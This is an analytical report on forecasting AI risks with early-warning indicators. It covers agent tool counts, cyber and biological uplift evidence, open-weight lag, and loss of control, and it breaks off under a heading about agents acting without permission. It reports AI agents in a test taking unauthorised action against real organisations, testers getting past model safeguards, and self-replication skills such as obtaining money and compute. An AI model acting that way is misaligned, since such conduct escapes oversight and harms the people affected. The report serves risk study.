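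Around 1948, American intelligence agencies began listing the actions the Soviet Union might take before it started a war. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warnings of war for about 25 years, set out the method in a textbook for analysts in the early 1970s. She defines an indicator as a step an adversary should or may take in preparing to attack. An indication is information that the adversary is taking that step. For example, calling up reservists is an indicator, and a report that the army has done so is an indication.

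Analysts need such a list because they often have too much information. American intelligence could read Japanese codes before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) examines why the attack was still a surprise. Wohlstetter wrote that the failure "was not for want of the relevant materials" (quoted in The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*). Officials missed the reports that pointed to the attack (the signals) among all the others (the noise). Anyone following AI has a similar problem, with new models, test scores and company announcements appearing every week.

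The military method only partly applies to AI because it assumes an enemy with a plan. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid based on more than two dozen cases since 1939, distinguishes sudden hostile acts from shocks to a system, such as financial panics, and from slow transformations, such as industrial revolutions. AI could cause any of these. A list of preparatory steps works well for a state planning an AI-assisted cyberattack, but nobody is directing AI progress as a whole. Secret sources help least with slow transformations, where the CIA found that people usually know what is driving the change but still fail to grasp its scale.

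Indicators are also easily confused with metrics, thresholds and incident reports. A metric is a quantity measured repeatedly, a threshold is a level that triggers a duty or a response, and an incident report describes something that has already happened. For example, AISI issued an incident report in 2026 when it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It also used a metric, the rate at which models carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and found that the rate was higher for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier OpenAI models. This metric would become an indicator if AISI stated beforehand what rate it would treat as evidence that a particular future had become more likely.

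### Building an indicator

Suppose the Bank of England worries that AI agents, which are models that take actions on a user's behalf, could cause a bank run by withdrawing many customers' money at once. An analyst first describes this scenario precisely enough to recognise it, then works out what would have to happen beforehand. For each step, she needs something she can observe, a threshold for it, and someone who will act when it reaches that threshold. The thresholds in this table are invented.

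| Step the bank run requires | Observable sign | Level that counts | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can move money | Published payment tools for agents | Number doubles in six months | AISI briefs the Bank of England |
| Many customers use them | Share of customers who bank through an agent | 5% | The Bank asks banks for detailed data |
| Agents pay without asking | Share of agents' payments that no person approves | 25% | Regulators consider requiring approval for large transfers |
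| Agents react alike | Share of agents that run on the same AI model | 50% | The Bank tests how banks would cope with simultaneous withdrawals |

AISI's list of obstacles to AGI, with evidence of progress on each, comes close to this but doesn't set a level for each sign or name a responsible official. Without set levels, people can argue indefinitely about whether a sign has appeared. A warning may also reach nobody who can act on it if no official is named. UK AISI's job advertisement *Product Lead, Strategic Awareness* describes someone who writes quick briefs on new developments, makes sure they reach decision makers and asks for feedback. This role delivers the warning, but a department or regulator still has to respond.

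Grabo's analysts based their lists on logic, historical precedent, what they knew of an adversary's military doctrine, and how the adversary had behaved in recent crises. She considered crises that had ended in war especially useful, because the preparations had undoubtedly been real. Forecasters have no comparable case of AI agents causing a bank run or AI systems automating AI research, so their indicators depend much more on reasoning about what they would expect to happen.

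Even with good precedents, an indicator list has limits. Grabo warns that a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the listed steps, and that intelligence services will observe only some of those. The last steps before an attack are among the hardest to detect in time. The timing of a step can also mislead. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been at the border since early May, while the Soviet Union prepared its 1956 intervention in Hungary within days. Agencies therefore stopped classifying most indicators as long-term or short-term. They also dropped some very slow preparations, such as a programme to build submarines, because they were too weakly linked to any particular war. A new data centre is a weak AI indicator for much the same reason, since its owner could use it in almost any scenario.

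### How much should one sign change a forecast?

Grabo thought that ticking items off a list had never produced a warning, because someone still has to judge what the signs mean together. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes part of that judgement explicit. Suppose a team gives fast AI progress a 10% chance and slow progress 90%. It has chosen a sign with an 80% chance of appearing if progress is fast and a 20% chance if progress is slow. When the sign appears, the probability of fast progress becomes:

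P(fast | sign) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

Out of 100 such situations, progress would be fast in 10, and the sign would appear in 8 of those. It would also appear in 18 of the 90 slow ones, so progress would be fast in 8 of the 26 situations where it appears. Seeing the sign raises the probability of fast progress from 10% to about 31%, but slow progress is still more likely because it was much more likely to begin with.

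The result depends on the ratio between the two chances, here four to one. A ratio of two would give 18%, and a ratio of eight would give 47%. Nobody can calculate this ratio from past cases of fast AI progress, so a team has to use its judgement and should write the ratio down before the sign appears.

A second sign with the same ratio would raise the probability from 31% to 64% if the two were independent, meaning that, whether progress is fast or slow, seeing one doesn't make the other more likely. Two signs from the same source are seldom independent. If an evaluator's method exaggerates progress, it will probably exaggerate both results. Suppose that, after the first sign appears, the second has a 90% chance of following if progress is fast and a 60% chance if it is slow. The ratio for the second sign is then only 1.5, and the probability rises to 40%. If the second sign is just a news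 story about the first, it adds no evidence. Grabo describes analysts in a crisis receiving many situation reports that repeated information from two days earlier. She advised them to file information by the date of the event instead of the date of the report, which also makes such repetition easier to spot.

The absence of a sign is also evidence. If the original sign does not appear, and the team would have noticed it, the chance of fast progress falls from 10% to just under 3%. If the team detects the sign only half the time it appears, not detecting it lowers the chance only to 7%, while detecting it still raises the chance to 31%. A government with poor access to AI companies should therefore treat seeing nothing unusual as only weak evidence against fast progress.

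### Five kinds of sign to watch

Most proposed indicators of AI progress draw on one of the following kinds of information. The delays are approximate.

| What the team watches | Source | Delay | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests by AISI, METR and others | Weeks to test, often months to publish | Scores stop rising once models pass every task |
| Internal use at AI companies | The companies' own figures | Until the company chooses to publish | The company decides what to count |
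| Computing power | Chip sales, data centres, developers' reports | Months, although buildings are visible earlier | The same chips can train a model or serve customers |
| Spread to open models | Tests of downloadable and closed models | Weeks after an open model's release | Closed models still in internal use are left out |
| Real-world incidents | Victims, developers and testers | Days to months, or never | Better reporting looks like more incidents |

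A team learns more by combining signs from different rows than by collecting more signs within one row, because the sources go wrong in different ways. If test scores rise, companies report more internal use and incidents become more frequent, a single faulty test can't explain all three. The rows still overlap somewhat. For example, researchers usually measure the open-weight lag from a closed model's public release, so the measured lag leaves out any months the company spent using that model privately.

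### Counting the tools of AI agents

AISI and the Bank of England have tried to build a new source of early warning signs. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked the tools that let agents read files, send emails, control a web browser or make payments. Many developers publish these tools on public websites in a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which appeared in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent access to one or more tools.

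Stein searched the software site GitHub and the registry Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped remove false matches such as documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The same model classified each tool by whether it observes something, reasons about it or takes an action that changes it. Fourteen people with machine-learning degrees classified samples without seeing the model's labels and agreed with them 81% of the time. They agreed 72% of the time on whether a server gives an agent access to an open-ended environment such as the web. To estimate use, Stein collected monthly downloads from two public software registries, which covered about a fifth of the servers.

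| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Servers able to make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

UK AISI's summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives 24% as the starting point for the rise in action tools, a difference too small to affect the finding. Software and IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. About half of the downloads with location data came from the United States, but one of the registries Stein used has mostly Western users, so the data probably miss much of the activity in China.

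The study also gives one example of an early sign. A developer published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. One case can't establish that developers regularly try out tools before companies offer them to the public, but if they do, counting tools could give regulators several months' notice.

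Payments don't seem to have taken a much larger share of all tools. The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, while the number of tools of all kinds rose 36-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. Still, a regulator who saw only the 34-fold rise could mistake the format's general growth for a shift toward finance. Stein does find more action tools for high-stakes financial jobs than the overall relationship between a job's stakes and its number of tools predicts. But that relationship explains only about 3% of the variation between jobs, so it is a weak standard of comparison.

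Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they count every installation, and a developer who sets up a new virtual machine every day may install the same server each time. Stein also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has six tools that edit files and four that read them, each installation adds six action uses and four observation uses, even if the agent only ever reads. The shift towards action tools is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the 65% figure doesn't measure the share of agents' activity that consists of actions. Tool counts also depend on the unit used. *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English*, by the security company Island, found 475,865 tools in 33,563 published server builds, a total that isn't comparable with Stein's.

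So far, AISI has a useful metric but not a finished indicator. Stein leaves for future work the question of how concentrated agents' payments would have to be to threaten the financial system. Until that is known, the Bank of England can use the data to decide which firms to question, but it can't infer from any particular count of tools that a bank run has become more likely.

### Why indicators stop working

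An indicator can stop being useful even while its data remain accurate. Once AISI's best models completed nearly all of its longest cyber tasks, further success on those tasks could no longer distinguish fast progress from slow. Teams can prepare for this by choosing a harder test before models pass the current one. Stein's tool count may become outdated for a different reason. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and the more agents rely on them, the less can be learned from a list of tools about what agents do. A tool that controls a browser, for example, could book a train or empty a bank account. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents start writing their own tools as they need them.

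Another weakness of figures from AI companies is that the companies choose what evidence to release. A company might exaggerate how much of its research AI has automated to impress investors, or understate it to avoid regulation. Suppose a company would publish an impressive figure 90% of the time if progress were fast and 60% of the time if it were slow. An analyst who put the chance of fast progress at 10% should then raise it only to 14% after seeing the figure. Grabo lists vulnerability to deception among the lasting problems of warning, though a company can also mislead without lying, by changing a definition. Governments could make these figures more useful by fixing the definitions in advance and checking the underlying records. Stein's download data have an advantage here because they come from software registries rather than the companies that build the models.

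The hardest problem is that a company can use a model for months before the public sees it. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for its cyber tasks, it grows 2.8-fold in seven months. The public might then have a model with a two-hour time horizon while the developer was already using one with a horizon of more than five hours. This is only an illustration, because the delay varies between models and an early version may be much less capable than the finished one. But any indicator that relies on released models will lag by at least the company's delay plus the time evaluators need for testing.

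The delay between a model's first use inside a company and its public release matters more for some dangers than others. Criminals generally can't use a model before its release unless they steal it, so for many kinds of misuse the release date is the right starting point. But if a company's models start speeding up its own research, public tests may not show it until a later generation of models comes out. AISI's access to models before release shortens the delay. It tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and in July 2026 it reported on tests of the systems that AI companies use to monitor models internally. Requiring companies to notify the government when their staff first start using a more capable model would give an earlier warning than a test just before launch.

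### False alarms and late warnings

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes the choice that an analyst with incomplete evidence faces between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more. A team largely makes this choice in advance when it sets the threshold at which an indicator triggers a warning. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms.

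In this invented example, progress is fast in 10 of 100 situations and slow in the other 90. Every alarm leads to a £10 million response. The table shows the total cost under two assumptions about the damage when a team misses fast progress.

| Level that counts | Fast cases caught | False alarms | Total cost if each miss costs £100 million | Total cost if each miss costs £300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
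| Low | 9.5 | 45 | £595 million | £695 million |
| Medium | 8 | 18 | £460 million | £860 million |
| High | 5 | 4.5 | £595 million | £1,595 million |

The medium level is best when misses are less harmful, even though 18 of its 26 alarms are false. If misses are more harmful, the low level is best, and more than four in five of its alarms are false. A team may therefore be doing its job well even if most of its alarms are false, but this is hard to explain to a minister who has responded to several of them.

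Intelligence agencies have often held back warnings. The CIA says analysts do so partly because they fear crying wolf, being wrong or annoying their superiors. Even a correct warning may not help if leaders reject it. Grabo recalls that analysts using indicators correctly forecast both North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950 and China's later intervention, but hardly anyone believed them.

It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. The United States didn't attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in 1962, but Grabo argues that a Soviet analyst who expected an attack would have been right, because the Soviet Union removed the missiles to avoid one. Similarly, if a company strengthens its safeguards after a warning and nothing happens, the warning may have prevented harm. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues against sorting warnings simply into successes and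 failures. Officials reviewing an AI team's warnings should therefore ask what the team knew at the time, how people responded, and whether the danger materialised.

Governments can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A rise in the number of payment tools might justify a few interviews with banks, which would waste little effort if the rise meant nothing. Stein recommends using tool counts for early, exploratory questions like this and following up with surveys and usage data. Restrictions on what agents may do with customers' money would need stronger evidence, such as a high share of unapproved payments in the banks' own records.

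## From model capability to cyber and biological threats

Most indicators that government teams watch measure what AI models can do, but a minister responsible for hospitals or power stations needs to know how much more harm people are likely to do with those models. To estimate this, analysts work through a chain of conditions. The model has to be capable of helping with the harmful task, which is usually the only condition a capability test covers. Someone who intends harm has to get access to the model, overcome the safeguards developers use to stop it from helping with dangerous requests, and have enough skill to use its help. The defender also has to fail to stop the attack.

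### One capability gain, several levels of risk

In this invented example, 100 criminal groups try to break into hospital computers every year. Each group has a 10% chance of mounting a workable attack, and defenders fail to stop a quarter of the workable ones. The hospitals suffer 100 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5 successful attacks a year. Then a new model raises the chance of a workable attack from 10% to 40% for any group that uses it.

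| Situation | Groups using the model | Workable attacks that defenders miss | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | None of 100 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Closed model with strong safeguards | 5 of 100 | 25% | 2.9 |
| Downloadable equivalent, better defences | 80 of 100 | 10% | 3.4 |
| Downloadable equivalent, same defences | 80 of 100 | 25% | 8.5 |
| Downloadable equivalent, same defences, 50 new groups | 130 of 150 | 25% | 13.5 |

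The gain in capability is the same in the last four rows, but successful attacks rise by 15% in one and more than fivefold in another. An official who knows only that the model made attackers four times as effective can't tell which row to plan for.

Simple multiplication also leaves out how real conditions depend on each other. The groups that are best at overcoming safeguards are probably already skilled, so they may gain less from the model than the average group. If so, even the small rise in the second row would be an overestimate. The table also does not distinguish between an attack that closes a hospital for an hour and one that closes it for a month.

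Safeguards do more to delay misuse than to prevent it. The AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but some took much more effort than others. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get harmful biological answers from one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A novice would probably take far longer. Protection against other kinds of misuse was often weaker, and more capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Analysts therefore have to test safeguards separately from capability, and for each kind of misuse.

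### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are networks of computers that resemble real targets, to test whether a model can combine its skills into a whole attack. The model attacks the network without human help, and evaluators record how many stages it completes. AISI's Trends Report gave results for the first three of nine stages in one range. Models completed the easiest of the three increasingly often but seldom completed the other two, even though AISI scored each stage separately.

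By spring 2026, two models had finished one of AISI's simulations. Within months, models had gone from failing at individual stages to completing an entire attack under test conditions. AISI may have used a different simulation from the one in the Trends Report, so the results can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

How to interpret such a result depends partly on how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in two of every ten attempts. If attempts are independent and failures have no consequences for the attacker, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Failures have no consequences in AISI's ranges, because the ranges have no active defenders. Now suppose that, in a real network, each failure has a 50% chance of alerting someone who shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding then falls to about 33%. Because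 the same test score is consistent with both figures, ministers would learn more from adding defenders to the simulations than from making the networks larger.

### What the National Cyber Security Centre predicted

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) starts its forecasts with the attackers. In January 2024 it published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which estimated how much uplift three groups of attackers would get from AI over the next two years. Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with AI than without it. The NCSC's scale has four levels, from lowest to highest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

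| Attackers | Intent | Deceiving people | Malicious software and similar tools | Moving through a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | High | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal |
| Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised criminals | High | Uplift | Minimal | Minimal |
| Novice criminals and activists | Opportunistic | Significant, from a low base | Moderate, from a low base | None |

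The NCSC expected AI to help novices most, but mainly with getting into accounts and devices. It thought more advanced uses would need good data, money and expertise in both AI and cyber operations, which favoured strong states. That implied more attacks by weak attackers and only a modest change in the most damaging attacks. The forecast assumed no major AI breakthrough, and the NCSC told readers to keep that assumption under review.

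The NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. The NCSC still expected AI to improve existing techniques more than create new ones. It considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and thought skilled people would have to stay involved. But it warned that "technical surprise is likely".

Much of the 2025 assessment is about defenders. Attackers were already exploiting some newly disclosed software flaws within days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten that time further. It thought there was only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, so it expected a divide between organisations that kept up and those that didn't.

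Faster attackers affect some organisations more than others. Suppose AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a new flaw from five days to one. An organisation that takes 30 days to install the repair was exposed for 25 days and is now exposed for 29. One that takes five days was not exposed before and is now exposed for four. The slow organisation is still in more danger, but AI has made a bigger difference to the fast one, which used to install repairs in time and no longer does.

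### How the forecasts have done

The NCSC uses the probability yardstick, on which "unlikely" means about 25% to 35% and "highly likely" about 80% to 90%, but several of its forecasts lack a measurable outcome.

| Date | Forecast | Probability | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Incident totals alone can't isolate AI's effect |
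| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | Probably right, since the best models failed most apprentice-level tests in early 2024 |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Unresolved, but the probability now looks too low |
| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lag or don't change | Realistic possibility | No agreed measure of vulnerability |
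| November 2026 | A ransomware attack on critical infrastructure uses AI-powered malware by 2028 | Highly likely | Unresolved |

The forecast about full automation is the most informative because later evidence bears on it directly. Two models have completed a simulated attack unaided, and AI agents in tests have taken unauthorised action against real organisations. Neither result is conclusive, since the simulation had no defenders and the NCSC didn't define "advanced". Still, a forecaster starting afresh in December 2026 would have good reason to put the probability above 35%. The NCSC seems to have become more worried too, as it published a post that month titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

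In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC also said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI effectively, as it had forecast. This is a weak indicator, because recorded attacks can also increase when criminals find a profitable target, a war begins, or victims report more incidents. A better indicator would be the share of investigated attacks in which forensic evidence shows that AI did work the attacker couldn't have done alone.

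The NCSC's 2026 annual review covers September 2025 to August 2026. In that period, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and known software flaws. This fits the NCSC's expectation that AI would mostly strengthen old techniques, but it would also fit if AI had made little difference. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), part of the same review, officials judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

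### The warning about critical infrastructure

The November warning about critical national infrastructure, which includes energy, transport, health and food, comes from the same review. In the review, the NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on this infrastructure, blocking a victim's systems or data and demanding payment. The headline of the NCSC's official announcement, *Cyber chief*, gives no probability.

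The forecast of an 80% to 90% chance of such an attack would come true if a criminal gang used AI-powered malware to lock an airport's office computers for an afternoon, so the figure shouldn't be read as the chance of power cuts. Investigators may struggle to establish whether AI played any part in the malware. The NCSC could make the forecast checkable by saying what would count as AI-powered and who would decide.

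The NCSC gives a lower probability for widespread attacks. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports the NCSC's assessment that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure at scale, which means a 55% to 75% probability on the yardstick. The lower figure makes sense because widespread attacks are harder to carry out than a single one. Officials deciding how much to spend should give this forecast more weight because it covers attacks at scale.

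Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, also said on 3 November that there was "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*). His prediction isn't evidence that AI-assisted attacks rose in November, and the review's data stop at the end of August.

Hackers did attack supermarkets that autumn. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports that they interfered with refrigeration at French shops in October, forcing retailers to throw away food, and that attacks were suspected in several European countries in November. It doesn't attribute either wave to AI. The attacks are better evidence about the last condition in the chain, because they exposed poorly protected equipment that a more capable attacker could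 also reach.

Intent seems to be the least uncertain condition for hostile states. Constantin reports that Britain and the EU blamed a Russian intelligence unit for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that China intends to use AI against critical infrastructure, and considers China the state best placed to do so. When a state already has the intent, a gain in capability or access can increase the danger.

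In 2025 the NCSC expected that only highly capable states could exploit AI fully in advanced operations, while most other groups would use or adapt existing commercial and open models. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Russian hackers have been adapting open models to their intelligence needs instead of developing their own. If a major cyber power finds this worthwhile, freely downloadable models matter for forecasts about both hostile states and petty criminals.

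The government is responding by funding cyber defence, with £60 million for the first phase of a national Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy, according to ITPro. Finding weaknesses reduces the risk only if organisations then repair them, and Horne complains that they have put off paying for repairs for decades.

### Biology and chemistry

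The difference between passing a test and causing harm is larger in biology and chemistry than in cybersecurity. A model can carry out steps of a cyberattack directly on computers, but a biological or chemical weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. AISI's evidence covers expert knowledge, written plans and help in the laboratory, and it is strongest for knowledge.

The AI Security Institute gave models more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts in relative terms. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, models beat experts by almost 90%. These results show that models can give good written answers to hard questions,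 including some that draw on practical experience, but not that someone could carry out the advice.

AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for a difficult biology experiment. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so how much the success rate rises depends on where it starts. For example, a success rate of 20% with only the internet would become 54% with AI, and a rate of 50% would become 82%.

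The evidence about practical work is weaker. AISI's Trends Report states that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But the report gives no success rate for a comparison group. Diligence could also explain the link between use and success, since more diligent novices may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully.

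Researchers tested practical uplift more directly in a randomised trial published in 2026. They assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without AI models from mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% in the group without AI. If the groups were about the same size, those percentages represent four and five people.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since about 95% of the AI group failed, but it is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. With so few successes, a standard calculation gives a range of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's, so AI could have cut the success rate by about 80% or nearly tripled it. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even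 a doubling from 6.6%.

AISI's planning experiment and the randomised trial are compatible, because a model can help a novice write a much better plan and the novice can still fail in the laboratory. Neither result is strong evidence about people with scientific training, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from better planning. The trial also can't show what the models of late 2026 would do.

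| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Models' answers compared with experts' | Models have expert-level knowledge | Whether anyone can use it |
| Plans written by non-experts | AI greatly improves novices' planning | Whether novices can carry out the plans |
| Randomised laboratory trial | Most novices still failed with mid-2025 models | Smaller effects, trained users and newer models |

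The laboratory trial deserves more weight than the knowledge tests in assessing the national-security risk from unskilled individuals. It does not show that this risk is negligible, because even a small rise in the success rate can matter when a single success could kill many people. The evidence for chemistry is weaker still, since the trial covered biology and models outperformed experts by less in chemistry. A larger trial that included trained scientists and current models would reduce the uncertainty more than another set of written questions.

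### Open-weight lag as a forecasting tool

Access can change suddenly when a company releases an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse some requests, and switch off any monitoring. The developer can't withdraw or repair the model later. Forecasters therefore track the open-weight lag, the time between the release of a closed frontier model and that of a freely downloadable model of equal capability.

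In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed models in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each leading open model with closed models that performed about as well on the same evaluations, then compares their release dates. Two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed similarly to closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The tests included individual cyber tasks and simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

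An analyst can forecast when an open model will match a closed one by adding the lag to the closed model's release date. If a company releases a closed model in January and the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open equivalent should appear between May and August, which gives defenders a rough deadline. AISI calls the time between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it an "adaptation buffer". If AISI tests the closed model two months before release, the buffer grows to 6 to 9 months. That may be long enough to repair a known flaw across government, but few hospitals could replace all their old equipment in that time.

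The forecast depends on closed models continuing to improve at a similar pace. AISI's July estimate works backwards from open models, which usually have a closed predecessor of similar ability. An open equivalent of an unusually strong closed model may take much longer to appear. Working forwards from closed models makes the average lag too short if the models with no open match yet are left out. The latest range is based on only two recent open models and overlaps with the range for 2025, so the narrowing is suggestive but might not last.

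In an early check later in July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with offensive cyber work.

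A model can be much less capable than frontier models while being only a few months behind them. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, closed models with a lead of 4 to 7 months can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Officials should therefore not treat Kimi K3's poor performance relative to frontier models as evidence that they have years to prepare.

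The cyber estimate doesn't apply to biology or to AI in general. Even on general tests, the size of the lag depends on what researchers measure. In late 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open models were four months behind the frontier on a broad index of benchmarks, and up to eight months behind on the length of tasks they could complete. The institute suggested that developers behind the frontier may focus more on well-known benchmarks, or that open models may have more trouble with long tasks.

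Open models could lag further behind closed ones in biology than in cyber, or less far. A developer can leave certain dangerous material out of an open model's training data. AISI cites early evidence that this can remove harmful knowledge while keeping useful knowledge, though researchers don't yet know how well it works in practice. Such a model could match a closed one at programming but lag behind it in biology. A developer that doesn't exclude this material might close the gap quickly, since it is easier to prepare a model for written biology questions than for long cyber operations.

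Closed models tend to have their strongest safeguards against biological misuse, so an open model of equal ability would remove more protection in biology than in cyber. It still wouldn't give a novice laboratory skills. Before setting a deadline for public-health defences, a forecaster would need to measure separately how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology, testing practical help as well as knowledge.

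## Loss of human control and AI that automates AI research

Forecasts about loss of control concern harm that an AI system might cause without anyone wanting it to, whereas forecasts of cyber and biological attacks start with a person who intends harm. People lose control when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. The loss can be brief and local, as when an agent ignores its instructions until someone switches it off. It could also be permanent, if a very powerful system pursued goals nobody had given it and nobody could stop it. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the loss of control over very powerful systems as hypothetical but potentially catastrophic, and notes that many experts take it seriously.

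### Four conditions for losing control

Humanity has never permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, so forecasters have no past rate to extrapolate from. They can still break the risk into four conditions: the system is able to evade human control; it tries to; it has access to what it needs, such as money, computers or passwords; and people fail to correct it in time.

In this invented example, three analysts estimate the chance that people will permanently lose control of a powerful system by the end of 2030. They give each percentage assuming that the conditions above it hold.

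| Condition | Ada | Bea | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system is able to evade control | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| It tries to | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| It has or gains the access it needs | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| People fail to correct it in time | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| All four | 0.06% | 2.3% | 19% |

Carl's estimate for each condition is at most six times Ada's, but his overall estimate is 320 times hers because the differences multiply. This is partly why well-informed people can give such different probabilities of disaster.

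The conditions also tend to occur together. A company will probably give a more capable system more access, and people will find that system harder to correct. Suppose an official thinks Ada and Carl are equally likely to be right. If she averages their answers to each condition and multiplies the averages, she gets 2.9%. The correct method is to average their final answers, which gives 9.6%. The first method understates the risk by a factor of about three because it treats the conditions as unrelated.

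On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that in its latest cyber test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had spent five months building and securing the network, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to break in. A system that can do this may be able to gain access that nobody gave it, so capability and access overlap. But the network had no human defenders, and AISI had told the models to attack it, so the result provides little evidence about whether they would try this unprompted or get away with it.

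### Self-replication tests

A model that could copy itself onto computers its owners don't control might survive being switched off. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the skills this would take with RepliBench, a set of tests that cover steps such as obtaining money and renting computing power. AISI found that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

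The rise is steep, but an average over separate skills can hide a weak step. The models were best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep their access afterwards. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early steps, 40% at a third and 20% at a fourth would average 60%, but it would complete all four in a row only about 6% of the time. If it improved to 80% on the last two steps, its average would rise to 85% and its chance of completing all four to 52%. Forecasters should watch the weakest steps more closely than the average.

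AISI ran these tests in controlled, simplified environments. It warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to without being asked. The tests are therefore mainly evidence about the first of the four conditions. The detailed results, from the third quarter of 2025, are also getting old. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the cyber time horizon would have doubled about three times since then.

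### Agents that acted without permission

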